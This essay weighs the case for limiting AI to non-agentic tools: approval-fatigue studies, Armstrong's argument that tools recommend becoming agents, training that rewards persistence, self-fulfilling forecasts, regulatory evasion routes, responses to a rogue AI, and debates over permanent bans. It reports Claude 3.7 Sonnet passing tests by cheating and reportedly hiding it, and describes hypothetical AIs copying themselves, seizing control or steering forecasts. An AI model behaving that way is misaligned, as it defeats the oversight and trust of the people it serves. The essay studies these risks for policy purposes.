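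*The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) describes households whose agents fill grocery carts and negotiate bills in the background. It also cites a security company's data showing that two agents, Muse and Dots, had accessed corporate data at 39% of companies within six weeks of launch and 18% within two weeks, respectively. The security company has an interest in alarming its customers, and its figures measure how widely the agents have spread, not how much work they do.

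Businesses also use agents to sell. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* reports that Meta's business agents already answer customers and complete sales for more than a million businesses without human involvement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

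Companies have also started letting AI agents take some actions without a person's approval. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that, according to Meta's executives, people who have to approve every small action begin to do so reflexively. Muse therefore asks for approval only for more sensitive actions.

The best evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the actions they were asked about. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers and show each of them one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked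 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its Claude Code plans, so the agent no longer stops for approval at every step. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about attacks on coding agents, agrees that approval fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation that auto mode is safe. Anthropic benefits when people let its agent run longer, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Even so, the test results suggest that a law requiring a person to click "approve" would add little safety.

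People do supervise agents better in other ways. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual actions. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems.

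How much people gain from letting agents run is less clear. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to software). But the most productive programmers may be the most likely to adopt auto mode, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better software. Branwen gives an older example from YouTube, which used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It then switched to a system trained to account for the later effects of its recommendations, and one of the engineers called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

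The evidence so far supports Branwen's claim that agents are more useful than tools. It also shows how easily a tool becomes an agent, since the same models can answer questions or run in a loop. But these companies were competing without any rule against agents. Their behaviour shows how strong the temptation to build agents is, though it can't show whether they would obey a rule that bound all of them.

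### When the best advice is to use an agent

A tool AI might also recommend that it be turned into an agent. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if someone asks an AI for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of everything that person has, including the AI itself, which may be more capable than any employee. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal, and this becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter.

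The plan might be less obvious. It could have many parts that together give the AI control, or it could copy the AI's software into another machine. It could even arrange for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice. None of this requires the AI to want freedom, since a search for the most effective plan could find such a plan simply because it works.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop has no reason to create an agent that never stops. The reply was that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan that involves such an agent. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't direct people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. That is a fair point about a program that only searches roads, but it has less force for one that searches all possible plans, including plans that change the program itself.

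The best reply to Armstrong is that people can reject any plan that gives the AI more access, or ask only for plans they could carry out without the AI. But they would have to recognise plans that give it more access even when these were disguised, and give up some of their benefits. In 2026, somebody who asks a chatbot how to keep up with overdue invoices might get the honest and sensible answer that an agent could do it. A series of good suggestions like this can make Armstrong's conclusion come true without any deception.

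Some evidence suggests that AI models already lean towards recommending AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and new businesses. AI appeared in 75% of the models' lists of five suggestions, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often it should have appeared, since AI may have been a good choice. In a stricter test, changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. The models probably learned this bias towards AI as a subject from text, and they weren't planning to gain access to anything. But it shows that a model's advice can favour AI without anyone asking for that.

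### Goals that training can produce

Training might also make a system goal-directed even if its developers only wanted good answers. Solving hard problems often requires getting past obstacles, so training on such problems rewards whatever helps a system do that.

If each attempt at an obstacle has an 80% chance of success, a system that tries once at each obstacle solves 80% of problems with one obstacle and 11% of problems with ten. A system that tries up to three times at each obstacle solves 99% of the one-obstacle problems and 92% of the ten-obstacle problems. Longer problems therefore reward persistence much more, and they may also reward finding extra resources or getting around a restriction.

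In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results without solving the problem. Some users reported that it then hid the cheating. Anthropic hadn't asked for this, but the model's training had apparently rewarded solutions that passed the tests.

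Branwen quotes a more extreme version from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A program given only criteria for a solution might search so widely that it finds a plan to acquire more computers and eliminate people who could interrupt it. If the program can manage its own search, it might start carrying out that plan before anyone sees an answer.

Cheating on a test is weak evidence for goals of that kind. The system may pursue a high score during one task without having any aim that lasts beyond it, and taking over the world would require aims that extend much further. Developers could also keep problems short, or avoid rewarding results at all, as Bengio and colleagues propose.

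As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, the examples also come from companies that were trying to build agents, so they can't show how much goal-directed behaviour would arise in a model trained only to predict or explain. But training a model only to predict may not prevent such behaviour. Branwen notes that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents quite well just by predicting text. It could act as an agent when prompted to, even though its training had never rewarded it for achieving anything in the world.

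### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose an AI publishes the chance that a town will run out of petrol next week. If the forecast is low, people buy as usual and the petrol runs out 10% of the time. If it is high, they rush to fill their tanks and the petrol runs out 98% of the time. Forecasts of 10% and 98% would both be accurate.

An AI might have a reason to prefer the second forecast. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an accurate forecast of *p*, the average error is

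*p* × (1 − *p*).

This is 0.09 for the forecast of 10% and about 0.02 for the forecast of 98%. If developers keep training the AI on how its forecasts turn out, it will score better by predicting a shortage and so causing one. Although they reward it only for accuracy, they are training it to steer the town towards whichever outcome is more certain.

Branwen suspects something like this may already happen with Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of a safe tool. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic it has to predict. If Google also tests different versions on users and keeps the ones they use most, the whole system learns from its effects on people. Branwen calls it a "secret agent" whose goal is hard to see.

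Scientist AI's fixed training data would remove this reward, though the system might still happen to give the harmful forecast. Asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer would also work in the petrol example. It would say 10%, and publishing that number would leave the town as it was. But this remedy can produce useless forecasts when publishing a forecast makes it false. If the AI predicts that the coast road will be clear, assuming nobody reads the prediction, and then everybody reads it, drivers will jam the road.

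People could also ask the AI a separate question about each announcement they might make. The AI would estimate a 10% chance of a shortage if they publish a low forecast and a 98% chance if they publish a high one. Each question has one correct answer, so the AI has nothing to choose between. People would then decide which forecast to publish and be responsible for the result. Bengio and colleagues would add a second copy of the AI to judge whether releasing an answer could do harm, without letting it change the first copy's forecast. These precautions are practical for an important public forecast but much harder to apply to a service that answers millions of private questions a day, where small influences could add up.

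### What a law limited to tools would have to detect

Lawmakers would first have to decide what counts as an agent. In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, one commenter classed a calculator as a tool and a driverless car as an agent. Others asked about cases in between, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a program that trades shares. Existing rules don't draw a line either. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), the EU's AI Act and the American standards body NIST both describe AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy". The paper argues that this is a mistake, because agents differ from other software in how they are built as well as in their degree of autonomy.

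If that is right, a regulator could use a yes-or-no test, such as whether software carries out a model's output without a person deciding to do so. That would be easier to check than a degree of autonomy, but an ordinary spam filter also does this, so the law would still need a capability threshold, as Aguirre's rule has.

It would also have to apply to more than the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It also suggests certificates that state an agent's level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a separate scale for what a system can perceive and affect. Both approaches could work for a finished product such as Muse, since Meta decides when it requires approval and which accounts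 it can use. A model on its own has no fixed level on either scale, because the next user can build different software around it.

The table shows what a law could limit and how someone could get around each limit.

| What the law limits | What inspectors need to see | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability to act alone | Results on long tasks | Build a better loop than the testers used |
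| Loops that act without a person | Software and logs of use | Run the model privately, or spread requests over many accounts |
| Access to email, money and computers | Which accounts an AI is using | Give the AI a person's own login |
| Decisions without human approval | Whether reviewers really check | Pay someone to approve everything |

Most existing tests of autonomy rely on measures of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). These can show what a model might do in a well-designed agent loop, but people often let it do much less. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In practice, Claude Code worked for less than about 42 minutes at a time in 99.9% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is how long a person would need and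 the second is how long the agent ran. A law based on capability could ban powerful question-answering systems along with agents, while a law based on how long agents run in practice would require monitoring users.

Even the developer often can't see whether a model is running in a loop. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it has no reliable way to link separate requests from customers who build their own software on its models. It had Claude judge each action by those customers' agents separately, and estimated that people were involved in some way in 73% of them. Some customers may have had human reviewers whom Anthropic couldn't see. A law could require customers to label their sessions and keep logs for auditors, but it couldn't do much about a model whose weights anyone can download.

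Human approval would be easier to test. Regulators could secretly insert dangerous proposals, as in Anthropic's study, and measure how many the reviewers stop. If reviewers stop only one in seven, the system is an agent for most practical purposes, even if it is called a tool. Regulators might do better to require approval for whole plans, which people seem to read more carefully, although users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because they noticed a danger.

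Testers can therefore measure how autonomous a product is, but if anyone can put a model in a loop, they can measure only how capable an agent it becomes in the best loop they have tried. Somebody may later build a better loop. To keep the most capable models as tools, governments would have to control who can run them, probably by keeping them in monitored data centres like those in the MIRI treaty.

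The law could exempt a program that sends reminders about unpaid invoices, because only the most capable systems threaten human control, and few organisations would have those at first. But if somebody stole a superintelligent tool, they might need only an afternoon to turn it into an agent. A pause that started early enough would prevent this theft, because nobody would have built such a model.

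## What a world limited to tools would gain and lose

People would find it easier to keep a rule against superintelligent agents if they didn't have to give up much. What they would lose depends partly on how many of the benefits they hope for, such as new medicines and faster science, they could get in other ways. It also depends on whether people with only tools could protect themselves from somebody who broke the rule.

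### Four substitutes

Carlsmith's list of substitutes includes four kinds of AI. Each lacks something that would make a superintelligent agent dangerous, and each has a price.

| Substitute | What it lacks | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic AI | Goals of its own | Speed, because people have to act on its answers |
| Agents with narrow or uneven abilities | Skill in some of the fields a takeover would require | Solutions that combine many fields |
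| Fast agents only somewhat better than people | Vastly superhuman ability | Ideas beyond the reach of slightly superhuman minds |
| Agents with short-term aims | A reason to gain power for later use | Long projects, unless somebody else plans them |

Carlsmith puts agents that care about how they act, rather than about results, in the same group as short-term ones.

The last two substitutes are harder to keep safe than they appear in the table. If an agent thinks 50 times as fast as a person, it does a year's worth of human thinking in about a week, and its owner can run thousands of copies. Together, the copies might be able to seize power even if none could alone. Short-term agents need someone to divide a long project into short tasks. A person doing this would limit the pace, while another AI doing it may need the kind of long-term goal that the rule was meant to exclude.

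### What tools and agents have achieved

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a tool. A biologist enters a protein's sequence and gets back a likely shape, with a confidence score for each part. DeepMind's researchers chose the problem and trained the program on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million structures. An agent would probably have added little, because the question was well defined and the data already existed.

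Drug discovery takes more human direction. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body for treating a lung-scarring disease, then to design a molecule, rentosertib, that acts on it. Scientists made and tested the candidates, and people decided at each stage whether to continue. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for safety studies took about 18 months. By mid-2025, after more than three years of human trials, the company had published results from only 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. An agent could have taken over more of the planning and laboratory work, but the trials would probably have taken about as long.

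The strongest case for agents comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, which settled a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company started with about 100 AI agents and scaled up to as many as 10,000. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours and used millions of dollars' worth of computing. Producing a version of the proof that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

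OpenAI's staff chose the problems, which included all six Millennium Prize problems then open, and launched the agents. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said they hadn't expected to solve any. People may also have contributed before the launch. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that rumours of a breakthrough had inspired the attempt. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster says OpenAI began only after hearing about their work. OpenAI says its staff and agents saw none of that work before its public release, but the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

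Buckmaster and Alpöge's project comes closest to testing whether people could have done the same with tools. They took much longer than 88 hours, and the work OpenAI credits them with doing first is on the Euler equations, a related problem. Claude and Codex can both work as agents, so the project shows what people can do with AI while directing the research themselves, rather than what they could do with a program that only answers questions.

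Requiring human approval of every message would have greatly slowed OpenAI's search. At 20 seconds for each of the 2.7 million messages, one reviewer would have needed 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half working years. At ten minutes each, which is more realistic for difficult mathematics, the review would have taken 225 working years.

But nobody had to follow the messages, because a computer could check the finished proof. A program that could only search for proofs, with no internet access, might do similar work. It would be autonomous and highly capable but not general, so Aguirre's rule would allow it under careful management. OpenAI used a general model, so it is unknown whether such a program could have found this particular proof.

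Agents' advantage is less clear in work that is hard to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected leading agents' papers. If that gap lasts, agents will do best at easily checked tasks, which people could also most safely give to a confined program. A rule against agents will mean giving up much more if the gap closes.

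Tools may also preserve human understanding in a way that agents don't. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that some mathematicians were excited by the result, while others worried that AI would weaken human understanding. People who work out a proof with a tool's help are more likely to understand it than people who receive a finished one from an agent.

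### When intelligence isn't the bottleneck

Greater intelligence helps less when something else limits how fast work can go. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for design and eight for trials and approval. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| | Design | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Tools make design four times as fast | 6 months | 8 years | 8.5 years |
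| A superintelligent agent makes design instant | 0 | 8 years | 8 years |
| The agent also halves the time for trials | 0 | 4 years | 4 years |

If trials take eight years with or without the agent, forgoing it delays the drug by only six months. If the agent can halve that time, forgoing it delays the drug by four and a half years. The disagreement about how much people would lose is largely about which case is closer to the truth.

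Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt new technology decades after its invention. Construction imposes similar limits, because a reactor with a better design still needs a site, permits, concrete and a connection to the grid.

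Kapoor and colleagues ask whether these limits could change, with computer simulations replacing some drug tests and regulators working differently. People could make such reforms without superintelligence. If reforms cut trials and approval to two years, the drug in the example would take two and a half years with tools and two with the agent. In either world, the reform would save far more time than the half year saved by replacing tools with the agent.

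Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and are not arguing for a ban. They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down. They think those people and many AI chief executives both assume that superintelligence would transform society by overcoming any obstacle. Some of those executives predict a century of progress within a few years.

There are serious reasons to think the gap could be that large. A superintelligent agent might design much more informative experiments, run thousands of them at once, or find treatments that need less testing. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that rapid advances in robotics are bringing physical work within AI's reach too. AI could then build laboratories as well as plan their work.

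Intelligence can also help by predicting which drugs will work, even if trials take just as long. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions reduced this to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. A tool such as Scientist AI might make those predictions, so the loss from forgoing agents would depend on how much better an agent's predictions would be than the tool's.

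The bottleneck argument applies least to the benefits that matter most to Carlsmith. Mathematics, software and much of the research on AI safety need no clinical trials and little construction, although safety experiments do need computing power. A rule that delayed medical progress by six months could slow alignment research much more.

### Aguirre's hope and Carlsmith's doubt

In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people could get almost everything they want from tools, and that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence. He says that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that some of the most capable systems, such as those that model proteins, are narrow. He would rather give good tools to the world's millions of scientists and engineers than fill a data centre with artificial geniuses.

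He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this a real downside. But he argues that medical advances would be of little use if AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society. He adds that if superintelligence offers some great benefit that tools can't, people can still build it later, once they know how to do so safely. This argument supports a delay but not a permanent ban, and it doesn't account for the people who would die in the meantime.

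A world limited to tools would still have many of AI's ordinary problems. Aguirre expects fewer jobs to disappear than if companies could replace workers entirely with agents, but he thinks many people would lose work over a period of years. Criminals could use tools to commit fraud or help make chemical weapons, and companies could use them to create addictive entertainment tailored to each person.

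Carlsmith agrees that less dangerous kinds of AI could provide many of the same benefits. But he guesses that the trade-offs will "bite harder" than advocates of strategies like Aguirre's tend to hope, and he wants advocates of restraint to be open about them. He doesn't estimate the loss, but the Navier–Stokes result may illustrate what he has in mind. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours could do up to 880,000 hours of work, or 440 working years. Better tools would make each mathematician more productive, but they wouldn't let anyone make 10,000 copies of the best one.

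The loss would also depend on whether the tools kept improving. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, people would mostly have to find better uses for models like today's. Aguirre's rule would allow more progress, especially in narrow systems. His optimism seems most plausible for medicine and engineering over the next decade or two, when trials and construction will still take years. Carlsmith's doubt is more convincing over longer periods, and for problems that can be solved almost entirely by thinking.

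### Finding an agent before anyone builds it

Tools could do much of the work of detecting a project to build a superintelligent agent. Software can compare satellite images, electricity records and sales data, then flag anything that looks odd. People usually have time to check the results before they act, because large data centres take months to build. Governments don't need a superintelligent agent to shut down an illegal project either.

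Hidden research on algorithms is much harder to detect. Carlsmith compares it to secret work on biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them but ran a huge programme at many sites for years, because the treaty had no effective means of verification. A superintelligent agent might notice clues that inspectors with tools would miss, but it could do little without enough evidence, and collecting that evidence might require the kind of surveillance that makes a long ban dangerous.

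If dangerous AI still needs a lot of computing power, people with tool AI can probably defend themselves by preventing anyone from building it. But prevention gets harder as algorithms improve, and it fails if even one project escapes notice.

### Stopping an agent that already exists

Once a superintelligent agent has escaped and copied itself around the world, people first have to understand what they are facing. In a scenario from *Infinite Potential*, a series of exercises run by the American research organisation RAND, participants had to advise the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. Time would be short, because in the hour that officials might spend discussing their response, 10,000 agents working only at human speed could do what would take one person five working years.

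*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic responses the US might be able to attempt alone. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage the machines the AI runs on. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings might still protect many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

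Another option is to shut down the internet. The US might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of its 12 main operators have their headquarters there. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, along with satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet.

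Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with AI tools. Some would copy themselves across computers to use up the processing power it needs, and others would hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer calls them tools because they would be narrow and have little or no agency, but programs that spread by themselves and adapt to an opponent are close to being agents. Vermeer recognizes that a hunting program might need the rogue AI's independence to beat it, and that people might then lose control of that program too.

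The defenders would have an important advantage because they could run their programs in whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits on a controlled hunter, but considers the idea speculative. He concludes that existing methods are unlikely to work reliably, which makes prevention more important.

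Others put more hope in preparing defences beforehand. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence. If that worked, it would also protect people from a dictator or company with an obedient superintelligence. Tools could help a great deal. Aguirre proposes a national programme in which AI rewrites existing software so that engineers can prove it secure. This would give defenders years to work at their own pace, though secure software wouldn't stop an AI from deceiving people or designing a disease.

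Bengio and colleagues think the world may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it, but building one is risky too. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that somebody breaks the ban and loses control of a superintelligence, and that people using tool AI would fail to stop it 90% of the time. The chance of disaster is then about 17% over ten years and 30% over twenty. Suppose also that a defensive agent built today would have a 30% chance of going rogue, but would otherwise provide complete protection.

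With these invented figures, people would be safer relying on the ban and their tools for about 20 years. If better defences gave them an even chance of stopping a rogue superintelligence, that period would grow to about 35 years. They could wait even longer to build the defensive agent if safety research was making it less likely to go rogue.

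## The case for never building superintelligence, and the case against

A ban that kept people safe for 20 or 35 years would still leave them to decide what to do afterwards. Carlsmith thinks they should plan from the start for restraint to end. Others want superintelligence prohibited with no end date, though many of them are asking for less than a permanent ban.

### Carlsmith's argument against permanence

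Carlsmith makes his case in a footnote to his March 2026 essay on restraint. It amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A permanent ban needs restrictions that are equally permanent, and strict enough to stop everyone who might build superintelligence.
2. Such restrictions are hard to sustain and may themselves be dangerous.
3. If the ban also costs people the main benefits of superintelligence, losing those benefits for ever could be catastrophic.
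4. A pause and tool AI therefore work best as stages on the way to something else.

The difficulty of enforcement and the loss of benefits are separate objections to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Even if tools could supply everything people wanted from superintelligence, somebody would still have to enforce the ban in the year 2500. And people might regret the benefits they had given up even if enforcement were easy and harmless.

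Carlsmith concludes only that a plan to avoid the alignment problem needs a next step that allows more progress on safety. He doesn't say how long a pause should last, or that anyone should build superintelligence as soon as they can.

He goes further in an appendix, where he guesses that deciding never to develop superintelligence "would be a serious mistake". More importantly, he thinks the choice "won't be an available option", because real efforts at restraint will be too imperfect. If that forecast is right, a world that tried to abstain for ever would eventually get superintelligence anyway, from whoever broke the ban first. Even people who would rather never build it would then have a reason to find out how to make it safe.

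### Until it is safe, for decades, or for good

The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025, is conditional. Its signatories want a prohibition that governments would lift only when there is a "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The institute's polling found that 64% of Americans agreed and 5% preferred the status quo, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

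The statement doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or how broad it would have to be. *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters from DebateUS, argues that neither condition can be cleanly met, so the ban would in effect be permanent. That overstates the problem, since scientists have reached broad agreement on disputed dangers before. But they could measure the damage to the ozone layer while it was still small, whereas the most convincing evidence about a superintelligence might come only from building one. If consensus required 90% of experts to agree, and 15% believed that control was impossible in principle, the ban would never end.

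In September 2026, Aguirre demanded that every country require companies to get a licence both before they develop an AI system and before they release it. A company would get one only if it could guarantee that the system is controllable and safe. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself. Licensing would be easier to administer because a regulator can decide without waiting for the whole scientific community to agree, though it could also get the decision wrong.

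Other campaigners ask for a ban lasting decades. In 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that begins with national laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the ban from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the final phase, researchers would build a proper science of intelligence and use it to develop transformative AI under human control.

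The MIRI treaty has a similar aim, although Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an open-ended treaty, but Bostrom points out that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Carlsmith's argument against permanence hardly applies to these proposals. He disagrees with their supporters mainly about how long a ban could last and what people should do in the meantime.

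The clearest demand for a permanent ban came in September 2026, when US Senator Bernie Sanders called for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar would end the pause once a new federal agency had set safety rules, but would keep the ban in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found, and the US would seek a ban in every other country.

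According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system could meet this definition without being an agent or being far better than human experts. The permanent ban might therefore cover Scientist AI and several other substitutes that are supposed to make a ban bearable.

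Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal it, so the ban would be "permanent" only in the sense of having no expiry date. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, said only that a ban would be a good thing "for the foreseeable future".

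### Reasons never to build it

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues that a ban is the only solution. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that there is "no technical solution in sight" for controlling AIs vastly smarter than people, and that AI is improving much faster than research into controlling it. He cites Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Even if one scientist solved the problem, he argues, nothing would stop another company from going ahead without the solution. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, he urged governments not to wait for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

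Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and many leading AI scientists think the danger is serious. Nuclear weapons also can't improve or copy themselves, or resist being switched off. Browne thinks the world has avoided nuclear disaster partly by luck, even with people in command of the weapons.

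These are strong reasons not to build superintelligence now. But "no solution in sight" supports a ban without a fixed end date, not one that continues after someone finds a solution. To defend a permanent ban, supporters need to argue either that no solution can exist or that even a controllable superintelligence shouldn't be built.

The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* tries the first approach, drawing on computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that people can make it probable, but never certain, that an AI shares human values. Yampolskiy thinks a probable solution may still be better than nothing, and the piece ends by calling for a global pause while people debate the matter. Engineers can't be certain that aircraft or reactors are safe either, so a lack of certainty is not enough to rule out superintelligence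 forever.

A better version of this argument starts from Carlsmith's doubt that people can sustain a ban for ever. They would also have to keep a superintelligence under control for ever, and they may get no second chance if they lose control, whereas governments can restore a ban that collapses. Suppose that the chance of losing control after a safe launch is 0.1% each year, and so is the chance of a ban collapsing, but that half the time governments restore the ban before anyone builds anything dangerous. Over 300 years, the chance of disaster is 26% with the superintelligence and 14% with the ban.

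A safe superintelligence might prevent other disasters. If those disasters have a 0.1% chance of happening each year, as Carlsmith assumes, the total risk under the ban rises from 14% to 36%. But launching a superintelligence is also risky. With these invented figures, building is safer than the ban only if the chance of disaster at launch is below about 14%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation shows that the difficulty of maintaining a ban forever is not, on its own, a reason to prefer building.

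The other approach is to reject even a superintelligence that stays under control. The 2025 statement lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control as concerns alongside extinction. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still leave most people with nothing useful to do. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe asks what economic role people would have if AI could do everything better and more cheaply. The post finds Bostrom's picture of a future without scarcity unsatisfying even if every technical problem were solved. Someone who feels this way may think the world would be worse after a successful launch than it is now, and safety research would not change their mind.

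The public might also never consent. If people have a right to decide together whether to create something more powerful than themselves, and they keep saying no, a conditional ban legitimately becomes permanent. Bostrom would answer that refusing also harms people. He writes that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because everyone alive will die of something anyway. That is true of individuals, but humanity has survived the death of every earlier generation.

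### What happened to earlier bans

Carlsmith's claim that lasting restraint is hard to sustain is easier to test, because governments have tried to prohibit dangerous technologies before.

**Biological weapons.** President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then ran the secret programme that Carlsmith cites as a warning. Biopreparat, an organisation within that programme, posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty failed to stop one of its main members for 17 years, although no country has used biological weapons on a large scale in war since it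 took effect.

**Human cloning.** Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries soon banned reproductive cloning in humans, and the UN adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical obstacles have shrunk, but nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. The taboo on a related technology, editing the genes of human embryos, proved weaker. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

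**Nuclear weapons.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for limiting a technology, but not for doing without it. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The treaty took effect in 1970, and nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. But the treaty set no date for the five countries it recognised as nuclear powers to disarm. Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes the idea as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons and stopping the rest of the world from getting them.

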